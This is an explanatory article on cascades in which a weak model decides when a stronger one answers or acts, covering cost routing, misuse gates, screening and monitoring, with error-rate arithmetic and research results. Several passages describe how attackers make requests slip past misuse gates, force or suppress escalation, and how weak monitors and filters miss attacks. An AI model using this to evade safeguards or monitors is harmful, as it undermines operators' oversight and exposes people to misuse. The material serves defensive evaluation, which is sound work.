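# AI cascades in which a weak model decides when a strong model acts: how they fail and how to check them

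## What a cascade is and what its weak model decides

An AI *cascade* is a sequence of models of rising cost in which an earlier model decides whether a later one runs. Suppose an online shop answers its customers with two language models, a small one and a large one that costs fifty times as much. A customer who bought three lamps with a gift card and a voucher has sent one back and asks how much money to expect. The small model drafts a reply, and a scoring program estimates that the draft has a 41% chance of being right. The shop's minimum is 80%, so the system discards the draft and passes the question to the large model, whose answer goes to the customer. If the score had been 85%, the customer would have received the draft, right or wrong, and the large model would not have run.

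Cascades are usually built to save money. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) estimates that a small business whose customers send 360,000 questions a month would pay about $21,000 a month if GPT-4 answered all of them. At the time, GPT-4 charged 150 times as much as the small model GPT-J for the same input text. The extra money is wasted on any question the small model would have answered correctly. The same design is also used for purposes other than saving money on answers. For example, a weak model can monitor a strong one, or choose what a strong one inspects.

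### The parts

The shop's small model is the *first stage*, which receives every case, and the large model is the *second stage*, which receives only the cases the first passes on. Passing a case up is called *escalation*, or deferral in some papers. The *gate* is whatever decides when to escalate, which may be a weak model, a classifier or something even smaller. The shop's gate is a separate scoring program, but it could instead be the probabilities the small model gave the words in its draft, which require no extra computation. The *fallback* is what the system does in place of the strong model's answer or action. If the large model is down, the shop can send the small model's draft, decline to answer, or hand the case to a person.

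A *router* differs from a cascade in when it chooses the model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, define routing as a single choice of model based on the query, and cascading as a sequence in which a larger model takes over if the smaller one's response looks insufficient. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a cascade adds the cost of the small model to every query, while a router avoids that cost when it picks the large model. At the shop's prices, and leaving out the cost of the decision itself, a hard question costs 50 units with a router and 51 with a cascade. For the extra unit, the cascade produces a draft that can be judged before the large model is called, whereas a router's choice must be based on the question alone. Moslem and Kelleher add that production systems often combine the two.

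A cascade can have any number of stages, but using more than two rarely helps much when the aim is cheaper answers. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks with nine confidence scores. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points of accuracy. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

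### Four things a weak model can control

In commercial products, the weak model decides which model answers each prompt. This is called *cost routing*. Microsoft sells it as "model router", a small trained model in its Foundry service that estimates how demanding each prompt is and forwards it to one of a pool of models. Microsoft currently lists versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in that pool.

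A gate can instead decide *permission*, meaning whether the strong model may answer or act at all. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system falls back on Opus 4.8 for these requests because it is weaker.

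In *screening*, the weak model reads everything and picks out what a stronger checker should look at. InfoQ (2026) describes an example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its "auto mode", a fast filter clears most of the agent's tool calls (commands to run or files to change) and sends only the uncertain or risky ones for deeper analysis. A screening gate can also have more than one cut-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a design with two, meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests that score below the lower cut-off pass, those that score above the upper one count as misuse, and a language model reads only those in between.

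Products can put one of these arrangements inside another. Claude Code's auto mode screens tool calls internally, but as a whole it is a permission system, because the result of the screening determines whether the agent's action runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the screening as targeting actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

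In the last arrangement, *self-escalation*, a weak model works through a long task and decides when to call a stronger one for help. There is no separate gate, so the model whose competence is in doubt is the only judge of whether it needs help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool of this kind, which lets a Sonnet or Haiku model call the larger Opus for a plan or a correction and then continue the task.

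### Why they fail in opposite directions

Every gate can err by missing a case it should have caught or by raising a false alarm over one that needed no action. The consequences of each error depend on what the gate controls.

| Arrangement | The weak model decides | A miss means | A false alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost routing | who answers | a hard question gets the weak model's answer | an easy question gets an expensive answer |
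| Permission | whether the strong model may answer or act | a dangerous request or action goes through | a harmless user gets a worse answer or none |
| Screening | when a stronger checker looks | nobody looks at a bad case again | the checker spends effort on a harmless case |
| Self-escalation | when a working agent asks for help | the agent carries on into a mistake | the agent pays for advice it did not need |

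The cost router in the first two rows sends hard requests to the strong model, while the misuse gate keeps dangerous requests away from it. Someone who wants the strong model's help with an attack therefore wants their request to look hard to the router and harmless to the gate. When the score is uncertain, a cost router should escalate, because the worst outcome is a larger bill, while a misuse gate should hold the strong model back. A toxicologist's difficult question about a nerve agent gives reasons both to use the strong model and to withhold it, and no single score for "difficulty" or "risk" can settle both decisions. A team that already has a cost router therefore can't assume it has part of a misuse gate.

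*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to do damage and doesn't need the strong model's answer. Through *forced escalation*, making the gate call the strong model needlessly, this attacker can run up the operator's costs and, with enough requests, slow the service for everyone else. Through *suppressed escalation*, keeping the gate from calling the strong model when it should, the attacker can make the system send out worse answers, or get a restricted request to a weaker model that is easier to manipulate into complying. Even a router meant only to save money therefore has security risks, and its builder has to ask whether an attacker would want more escalation or less.

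### How to describe a gate in numbers

The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous or hard cases that the gate fails to catch. If 200 of a day's requests are dangerous and the gate lets 10 of them through, the miss rate is 5%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless or easy cases that the gate flags. If it flags 100 out of 10,000 harmless requests, the false-alarm rate is 1%. Research papers mostly call these the "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate".

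Most gates produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes. A misuse gate with a threshold of 0.7 passes a harmful request that scores 0.65. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 stops that request, but also stops every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.7. Moving the threshold therefore trades misses for false alarms without making the gate better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

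The scores can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* means that stated confidence matches actual frequency. Of 100 answers given 80% confidence, 80 should be right, and if only 60 are, the model is overconfident. *AUROC* (the area under a curve that plots catches against false alarms) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so with an AUROC of 0.9, a dangerous request outscores a harmless one nine times in ten. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

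A weak model's confidence scores can easily be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless as a gate at any threshold because its right and wrong answers get the same score (an AUROC of 0.5). A model that reports 90% for all its correct answers and 85% for all its wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but a cascade that escalates only answers below 80% would escalate none of them. Checking the model's actual errors and raising the threshold to 88% would fix this. A single reassuring figure about a gate is therefore of little use without the threshold the gate runs at and the cases it faced.

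The gates that need the least computation are *probes*. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the activations of a model that is already running, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. If a model has 4,000 activations for each token (a word or a piece of one), the simplest probe has 4,000 weights. For each token, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then averages these sums over the text to get one score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds only this arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of running their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model for the same classification. Their findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

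### Where the idea comes from

The problem of when to hand over a case is much older than language models. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines with a *reject option*, which lets the machine leave a case to someone else. Rejecting more cases reduces errors but adds work, so the best rule compares the cost of each. If a mistake costs ten times as much as a manual check that settles the matter, the machine should reject a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. A cascade of language models complicates this because the rejected case goes to another model that can also be wrong, as *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out. If both models fail, the second one adds to the bill and the answer is still wrong. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, used a chain of 38 classifiers to find faces in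 photographs. The first looked at only two features of each patch of the image. They set it to let through every face in a validation set, but this setting also let through 40% of the patches without one. Any classifier could discard a patch for good, so the detector evaluated on average 10 of its more than 6,000 features per patch. Chen and colleagues brought the method to commercial language models in 2023. To predict the gold price from news headlines, their system tried GPT-J first and kept its answer if the score exceeded 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second inexpensive model, J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and called GPT-4 only if both fell short. This cut the cost by 80% against GPT-4 alone and raised accuracy by 1.5%. The largest saving on any of their tasks, at equal performance, was 98%. Safety researchers meanwhile took up a related structure called *trusted monitoring*, in which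 a weaker model that its developers are confident is not working against them reviews the output of a stronger one.

Viola and Jones wrote that the key measure of such a filter is its false-negative rate, and the same is true of every arrangement above. The second stage, however good, examines only what the first stage flags, so it can correct a false alarm but not a miss.

### Three ways for the decision to go wrong

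In *miscalibrated escalation*, the threshold for handing a case to the strong model is set wrong. The shop's scoring program gives 85% to drafts that are right only 60% of the time, so wrong answers pass a threshold that looked strict. A *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a gate was tuned on and those it handles in use, can make a previously sound threshold wrong even if nobody changes the system. If the scores still rank good drafts above bad ones, setting a new threshold with fresh data fixes the problem.

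*Capability mismatch* is harder to repair. A small model that lacks the shop's rule on vouchers cannot detect that its draft breaks the rule, and a weak monitor may fail to flag code whose flaw is too complex for it to analyze. The *capability gap*, the difference in ability between the model that judges and the model it judges or calls, then produces confident scores on the cases that needed escalation. Moving the threshold far enough to catch those cases can mean escalating nearly everything, which defeats the purpose of the cascade.

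In *adversarial routing*, someone writes a request so that the gate will misread it, and keeps trying new versions until one works. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic does not predict how often these attacks succeed, because the attacker is looking for requests that ordinary traffic does not contain.

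## Calculating what two stages miss together

A two-stage system's error rates depend on each stage's error rates and on the rule that combines their verdicts. A misuse filter with two classifiers can be set to block a request only if both flag it, or if either does. Doctors combine pairs of imperfect tests in the same two ways, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the arithmetic for both. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the first and second stages, and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, with each stage tested alone on the same traffic.

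### Two rules and one example

Screening cascades usually block a request only if both stages flag it. Under this rule, a harmful request can get through at either stage. The first stage clears it with probability m₁. If the first stage flags it, the second stage clears it with probability m₂. The system's miss rate is therefore m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂. The system blocks a harmless request only if both stages flag it, so its false-alarm rate is f₁ × f₂.

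If either stage can block a request on its own, a harmful request gets through only when both stages miss it, and the miss rate falls to m₁ × m₂. But either stage can also block a harmless request, so the false-alarm rate is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂, which is nearly f₁ + f₂ when both rates are small.

These formulas hold only if the stages err independently. This means the second stage is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not the first stage missed it, and likewise for false alarms on harmless requests. Real classifiers often violate this condition, but independence is the simplest assumption to start with.

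Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage misses 5% of the harmful requests and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The second misses 10% and flags 1%. Running the first stage on a request takes 1 unit of compute, and running the second takes 30. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful.

| What decides | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Second-stage runs | Bill in units |
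|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 99,990 | 0.09% | 0 | 1.0 million |
| Second stage alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,000,000 | 30.0 million |
| Both must flag | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% | 100,085 | 4.0 million |
| Either may block | 99.5 | 108,989 | 0.09% | 899,915 | 28.0 million |

The first stage sends 95 harmful requests and 99,990 harmless ones to the second stage, about 10% of the traffic. The second stage flags 90% of the harmful requests (85.5 on average) and 1% of the harmless ones (about 1,000). The cascade therefore misses 14.5 harmful requests on average, more than either stage would miss alone, but it blocks a tenth as many harmless requests as the second stage would alone.

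Even so, it blocks nearly 12 harmless requests for every harmful one, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.01%, the same two stages would reach a precision of about 90%. A shortcut for this calculation is to divide each stage's catch rate by its false-alarm rate and multiply the results. Here that gives 9.5 times 90, or 855, which is the factor by which two flags raise the odds that a request is harmful. *Agentic Security* (2026) applies the method to software that searches for security holes, where 5% of candidate findings are real. A scorer that catches 90% of them with 30% false alarms has a precision of 14%, and adding a judge that catches 85% with 10% false alarms raises it to 57%. Those stages are much weaker than the ones in the table, and the precision is higher only because real cases are much more common.

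### Where the bill comes from

The cascade uses 1 unit for each of the million requests and another 30 for each of the 100,085 that the first stage flags, for a total of 4,002,550 units. That is 13% of the 30 million units needed to run the second stage on every request. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the first stage's false-alarm rate determines most of the total. Each additional percentage point of harmless requests flagged adds about 300,000 units.

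When either stage can block, the second stage has to check everything the first stage cleared, because any of it could still need blocking. The total is then 28 million units, so a lightweight first stage saves almost nothing.

The saving also depends on the price ratio between the stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage misuse filter, in which the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit per request, the second adds about 0.3 units on average, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. The filter therefore costs about 57% less than running the second stage on everything, compared with a saving of 87% in the example. When so few requests reach the second stage, only a cheaper first stage can reduce the total much further.

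Böttcher and colleagues show that running the tests one after the other gives the same error rates as running both on everyone. When a case counts as flagged only if both stages flag it, their order doesn't affect the errors either, because swapping the stages leaves the formulas unchanged. The cheap stage goes first only to reduce the cost.

### Why the first stage sets the limit

If the second stage were perfect, never missing a harmful request and never raising a false alarm, the cascade would catch all 95 harmful requests that reach that stage and block nobody by mistake, but the other 5 would still get through. A team of human experts in second place would also miss those 5. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out the same problem in medicine in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. A patient who gets a false negative on the first test never gets the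 second, however sensitive it is.

Setting either m₁ or m₂ to zero in the formula leaves the other, so with a perfect first stage, the present second stage would still miss 10 requests. In the example, the second stage misses more harmful requests (9.5) than the first (5), so a team running this system should probably improve the second stage first.

The first stage remains the limit because it runs on every request and so has to be cheap. The second stage runs on only a tenth of them, so the operator can afford to replace it with a better model or add human review. The second stage's misses are also among the 100,085 requests that the system has already singled out. The first stage's 5 misses are among the 899,915 requests that nobody examines again, so an operator can estimate their number only by sampling traffic the system has cleared.

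A builder who sets a maximum miss rate M for the whole system can rearrange the formula to find the second stage's limit. The second stage can miss at most (M − m₁)/(1 − m₁) of what it receives. If m₁ is 5% and M is 10%, the second stage can miss 5.3%. If M is 5%, it can miss nothing. No second stage can meet a target of 2%, because the first stage alone already misses more than that.

This is why medical screening usually begins with a highly sensitive test and follows it with a more specific and often costlier one, an order that *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* recommends for tropical diseases. However, a more sensitive first stage also tends to flag more harmless requests. Suppose it could cut its misses to 2% only by flagging 25% of harmless requests. The cascade would then catch 88.2 harmful requests instead of 85.5, but its cost would rise from 4.0 to 8.5 million units and it would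 block 2,500 harmless requests instead of 1,000.

### When the stages make the same mistakes

The two stages' errors are not independent when the same features of a request mislead both. Both may miss an attack written in an obscure language, or wrongly flag a student's question about a famous computer virus. Let q be the share of harmful requests that both stages miss, and let m₁ and m₂ be their separate miss rates. If either stage can block a request on its own, the system's miss rate is q. If both must flag a request to block it, the miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − q, because adding the separate rates counts the shared misses twice. If m₁ and m₂ stay fixed, each additional shared miss therefore adds one miss to the system's total under the first rule and removes one under the second.

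The overlap, q, can't be larger than the smaller of the two miss rates. In the example, q is between 0 and 5%, so the cascade misses between 10% and 15% of harmful requests, and the either-may-block system misses between 0% and 5%. Böttcher and colleagues give these limits, called the Boole–Fréchet inequalities, for any number of tests. Tighter limits require more information than the separate error rates.

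The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with the two rules swapped. A cascade blocks only the harmless requests that both stages flag, which are between 0% and 1% of all harmless requests. The system that blocks a request when either stage flags it blocks between 10% and 11%.

Between these limits, statisticians add a covariance term to the product of the two rates, as in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease. For misses, the covariance is the correlation between the two stages' errors multiplied by √(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). For false alarms, f₁ and f₂ replace m₁ and m₂. The table shows the results for the million requests.

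| Overlap of errors | Both must flag: harmful missed | Both must flag: harmless blocked | Either may block: harmful missed | Either may block: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 0 | 109,989 |
| Independent | 14.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 108,989 |
| Correlation 0.1 | 13.8 | 3,985 | 1.2 | 106,004 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 12.5 | 9,954 | 2.5 | 100,035 |
| Complete | 10 | 9,999 | 5 | 99,990 |

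Shared blind spots do the most damage when either stage may block, because that rule relies on one stage catching what the other misses. Misses can rise up to tenfold, from the 0.5 predicted by multiplying the two stages' miss rates to 5, at which point the second stage catches nothing that the first does not. The cascade's misses fall slightly, because a request the first stage has missed adds no further miss if the second stage would have missed it too.

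Shared false alarms hurt the cascade most, because the second stage is there to clear harmless requests that the first stage flagged. With complete overlap it clears far fewer of them, so the number of harmless requests blocked rises from 1,000 to 9,999 and precision falls from about 8% to under 1%. The second stage would block the same 9,999 requests if it ran alone, so the cascade still saves money, but the first stage no longer protects any harmless users from being blocked.

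*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves the result for any number of parts. When errors tend to occur together, the probability that every part fails is at least the product of the parts' individual failure probabilities, and the probability that at least one part fails is at most what it would be if the parts failed independently.

A small correlation between two stages' errors can mean a large overlap. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second flags 1%, a correlation of 0.1 gives the cascade four times as many false alarms as it would have if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 means almost complete overlap, because the correlation can't exceed about 0.30 even if all of the second stage's false alarms fall among the first's. For misses of 5% and 10%, the maximum is 0.69. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the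 Layer* (Yang, 2026) therefore reports correlations between safety checks as a share of the highest value their error rates allow. Two of the language models in that study each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

Fanshawe and colleagues give a medical example of both effects, using data from 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers and cleared 90.1% of patients without cancer. If the results were independent, counting either positive result as an alarm would have caught 99% of cancers and cleared 81.1% of the other patients. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair caught 90% of cancers, and it cleared 86.4% of the other patients. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but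 the false alarms among the 1,299 patients without cancer clearly overlap. Asking one language model the same question twice in different words is similar to repeating the stool test. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that uses another provider, another kind of evidence or a fixed rule.

### Replacing the assumption with a count

The formula m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂ gives a cascade's exact miss rate without assuming independence if m₂ is the second stage's miss rate on the harmful requests that the first stage flags, rather than on all harmful requests. The two rates can differ. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative. With complete overlap in the example, the second stage misses only 5 of the 95 harmful requests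 it receives, or 5.3% instead of 10%.

A team can get the figures for both rules by running the two stages on the same labelled requests and counting the harmful ones that both miss and the harmless ones that both flag. Separate test reports on each stage do not contain these counts, however large the tests were.

The count matters more as the number of stages grows, because limits based only on separate error rates soon become too wide to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that if four components each work 75% of the time, those limits don't guarantee that all four ever work at the same time. Engineers sometimes fill the gap with a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other. The paper proves that if this model is wrong, more data narrows the estimate around the wrong value. Its alternative is to measure how often components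 succeed or fail together and calculate the full range of outcomes consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, going from ten such measurements to fourteen narrowed the range by 85.7%.

### Letting the first stage clear, block or pass on

With two cut-offs instead of one, the first stage can clear a request, block it or pass it to the second stage. Medical statisticians call a version of this rule "believe the extreme".

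In the example, the first stage can keep its lower threshold, which still clears 5 harmful requests, and add an upper threshold, above which it blocks 60 harmful and 200 harmless requests outright. The second stage then receives 35 harmful and 99,790 harmless requests. If its error rates stay the same on this middle group, it misses 3.5 harmful requests and blocks 998 harmless ones. The system now catches 91.5 harmful requests instead of 85.5, because the second stage can no longer clear any of the 60 most obvious ones. It also blocks about 1,200 harmless requests instead of 1,000. The cost hardly changes, since only 260 requests skip the second stage. The assumption about error rates is generous, though, because the requests in the middle may be harder than average.

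In the both-must-flag cascade, a better second stage could correct every false alarm. In the three-option cascade, even a perfect second stage could not correct the 5 harmful requests that the first stage confidently cleared or the 200 harmless ones that it confidently blocked.

The rule can still beat either stage on its own. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe that passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. It cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The error rose again when the probe passed on more than the best share of prompts, which suggests that the probe's verdict was better than Flash's on some of the clear-cut prompts.

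The outcome is much worse when the first stage is confident and wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a filter made of a list of text patterns, a lightweight classifier based on word frequencies, and a small neural network. The network reads only prompts that the classifier scores between 0.35 and 0.65. On familiar traffic, the classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968 (F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect). When the pattern list was placed in front of the classifier, it settled 18% of prompts and F1 fell to 0.909. Adding the network raised F1 only to 0.911, because just 1.9% of prompts reached the network.

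They then tested the cascade on 3,196 attacks from sources that were not in the classifier's training data. The stages before the network labelled 2,307 of them harmless. Sending the uncertain prompts to the network recovered 397 of these, so about 60% of the attacks still got through. The network alone caught 97.5% of the same attacks, but most of those that got through the cascade never reached it. The classifier gives almost no weight to words that were not in its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar language gets a low score instead of an uncertain one. Widening the band of scores treated as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 on these attacks from 0.478 to 0.573, but an attack that scores close to zero would reach the network only if the band covered nearly all the traffic.

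## Choosing when the weak model hands over

GuardChain let most of the unfamiliar attacks through because its classifier gave them low scores instead of uncertain ones. Any cascade that escalates doubtful cases needs a score that is uncertain where the weak model is wrong. The builder has to choose that score and decide how much doubt justifies paying to run the strong model.

### Signals that can trigger escalation

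Builders mostly choose among five signals.

| Signal | How the gate gets it | Extra cost | If the model is confidently mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | It combines the probabilities the model gave the tokens of its answer | None, if the provider returns them | The wrong tokens have high probabilities, so the answer passes |
| Stated confidence | It asks the model for a percentage | A few tokens, or a second call | The model reports a high percentage |
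| Agreement | It puts the same question several times and counts the answers | One run of the weak model per repeat | The same wrong answer comes back each time |
| Learned scorer | A small separate model grades the answer | Little to run, but training needs answers labelled right or wrong | The scorer catches only the kinds of mistake its training data contained |
| Probe | A small classifier reads the model's activations | Almost nothing to run, but training needs labels and access to the model's internals | The probe fails if the activations look like those behind a correct answer |

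Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with length however good the answer is. At 95% per token, a 10-token answer scores 60% and a 40-token answer scores 13%. Averaging removes this bias, but it can hide one doubtful token, such as the amount in the shop's refund reply, among dozens of safe ones. Some scores therefore use only the least probable token. Bouchard tested five token-probability scores and two scorers trained on right and wrong answers. In the two-model cascades that did best on the tuning data, the weak model's score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.80, which means it ranked a wrong answer above a right one 20% to 37% of the time.

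Stated confidence can be much worse. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-6-sol to judge whether texts contained hallucinations and to give a probability with each verdict. The model gave at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts. Those verdicts included 69% of its errors, which a gate that escalated only verdicts below 90% would have missed. The study also tested five *decision models*, which return a fixed verdict with a probability for each option instead of writing text. Four made only 10% to 30% of their errors at 90% confidence or more, and the fifth made 47%.

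The cost of checking agreement between repeated runs of the small model, relative to calling the large one, depends on the price ratio between the models. If the large model costs 50 times as much, sixteen runs of the small one cost about a third as much as one large-model call. If it costs only 2.7 times as much, those sixteen runs cost about as much as six large-model calls.

### The best rule

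Let p₁ be the weak model's chance of answering a query correctly and p₂ the strong model's. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let c be the price of calling the strong model on the same scale. If a wrong answer costs the shop $2 and a call costs 4 cents, c is 0.02. Keeping the weak model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − p₁, and escalating has an expected loss of 1 − p₂ + c. Escalating is therefore better when

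p₂ − p₁ > c,

which means that the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the price. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that no other rule has a lower expected loss.

The weak model's confidence estimates only p₁. Suppose the weak model has a 0.50 chance of answering query A correctly and a 0.70 chance on query B, and its confidence scores match these chances. The strong model's chances are 0.55 on A and 0.98 on B. A gate that escalates the least confident answers first will send A, for a gain of 5 points, although escalating B would gain 28. If only one query can be escalated, this gate averages 62.5% accuracy, while escalating B would give 74%. Choosing at random would average 68%, so the confidence score does worse than chance here even though it is perfectly calibrated. Moving the threshold can't help, because any threshold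 that escalates B also escalates A.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the expected loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the gain from escalating and the price. At a price of 0.10, escalating A needlessly loses 0.05, while failing to escalate B loses 0.18. A gate can therefore make mistakes on cases where the gain is close to the price and lose little, provided it finds the cases where the strong model would help most.

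### When the weak model's confidence is enough

Most cascades use confidence anyway, partly because measuring p₂ would mean running the strong model, which the cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that confidence does as well as the best rule if sorting queries by p₁ gives the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is a strong model that is equally reliable on every query, because p₂ is then constant and subtracting it leaves the order unchanged.

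Handing over when the weak model's confidence is low can also work if the same queries are hard for both models, as long as the strong model's chance of being right falls more slowly. If the strong model loses 3 points for every 10 the weak model loses, the gap between them still widens as the weak model's confidence drops. From B to A, however, the weak model lost 20 points and the strong model lost 43, so the gap narrowed and the order reversed.

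Confidence is also a poor signal for handing over when the second model is a specialist. A general model backed by a coding model will be unsure about an obscure history question and pass it to the coding model, which is worse at history. Escalation is also wasted when some recorded answers are wrong at random. Both models do no better than chance on those queries, so escalating them costs money without correcting any errors. Distribution shift can also make confidence unreliable.

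For these settings, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small model to predict the gain. The builder runs both the weak and strong models on a labelled sample and records +1 where only the strong model is right, −1 where only the weak model is right, and 0 elsewhere. The trained predictor estimates the gain for a new query without running the strong model, and the gate escalates if the estimate exceeds c. Another version predicts the strong model's confidence and subtracts the weak model's actual confidence. Both approaches did significantly better than confidence alone in the settings with specialist models, noisy labels and distribution shift.

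The advantage is smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Bouchard trained scorers on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize the question and the answer. Training them to predict the gain, instead of whether the weak model was right, improved the cascade on four of five benchmarks, by up to 2.7 percentage points. But the gain-trained scorer beat the best score based on token probabilities, which the weak model produces anyway, by at most 0.7 points, and it did worse on two benchmarks. A team without a large labelled sample therefore loses little by starting with token probabilities, unless it has reason to think its strong model is a specialist.

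A builder who trains the models as well as the gate can train them jointly. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) base their training objective on the rule that minimizes expected loss, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer plus a penalty for each model that ran. Each classifier can then specialize in the cases it will receive. They note that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers it chooses between, so a team that plans only for the labels its models need may end up with a poor gate.

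### What a good score adds

A builder who has a fixed budget rather than a fixed price per error can set the thresholds using the same comparison of gain and cost. Bouchard proves that when the thresholds are optimal, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected further cost is the same at every threshold. The ratio is measured on the cases that score exactly at the threshold. Suppose an extra dollar spent at the first threshold of a three-model cascade corrects four answers, and an extra dollar at the second corrects two. Moving a dollar from the second to the first would correct two more answers for the same total cost, so the thresholds are not optimal.

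A builder can apply this by estimating both ratios from labelled cases near each threshold and shifting escalations towards the threshold with the higher ratio. The accuracy of Bouchard's automated search of this kind stayed within 0.12 percentage points of that from trying every combination of thresholds.

Bouchard also derives what a score is worth compared with escalating the same number of queries at random. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the weak and strong models. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy for a two-model cascade is

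a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

AUROC₁ measures how well the score separates the weak model's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score, computed from the weak model's answer, separates the queries the strong model would get right from those it would get wrong. AUROC₂ is subtracted because, if low scores predict failure by both models, the cascade hands the strong model queries it can't answer.

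Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong one 80%, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. If AUROC₂ is 0.60, the score adds 5.6 percentage points of accuracy over random escalation. If AUROC₂ is also 0.80, it adds 2.4 points, and at 0.95 it adds nothing. A test report that gives only AUROC₁ would be the same in all three cases.

Bouchard checked this with simulated scores whose AUROC₁ stayed at 0.90. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using the score to decide when to escalate beat random escalation by 3.9 points when the score reflected only whether the current model was correct. It did 1.1 points worse than random escalation when the score mostly reflected how hard the query was for every model. A team can calculate both AUROCs by running the strong model once on a labelled sample.

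Real scores fall short of 0.90, but with every score, two-model cascades still beat the best affordable single model on every benchmark. The smallest gain was 2.1 points, from an embedding-based scorer on MATH, and the largest was 8.2 points, from an average of token-level uncertainty on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Bouchard chose the models and thresholds on half of the queries and measured accuracy on the other half, in 50 random splits, so these gains don't come from tuning on the test questions.

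### When more escalation lowers accuracy

The best rule also implies that escalation can do harm even if it is free, because p₂ − p₁ can be negative. Liu, Xue and colleagues observed this with their decision models. They put the most accurate model first and weaker ones after it, reversing the usual order, to test whether the weaker ones could help where the best one was least confident. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated texts caught and the share of sound texts cleared.

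Escalating the least confident 20% to 30% of verdicts raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model for factual contradictions, invented facts and claims unsupported by a source document. The later models could correct some of the verdicts that were close to guesses, but escalating more eventually lowered accuracy because they replaced right answers with wrong ones. For texts that contradicted themselves, every escalation rate tested lowered accuracy, so the best cascade never used its second model.

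The researchers chose the best escalation rates on the same texts they scored, but choosing them on separate texts lowered the results by at most 0.5 points. The cascades for the first three types of hallucination matched or beat gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost.

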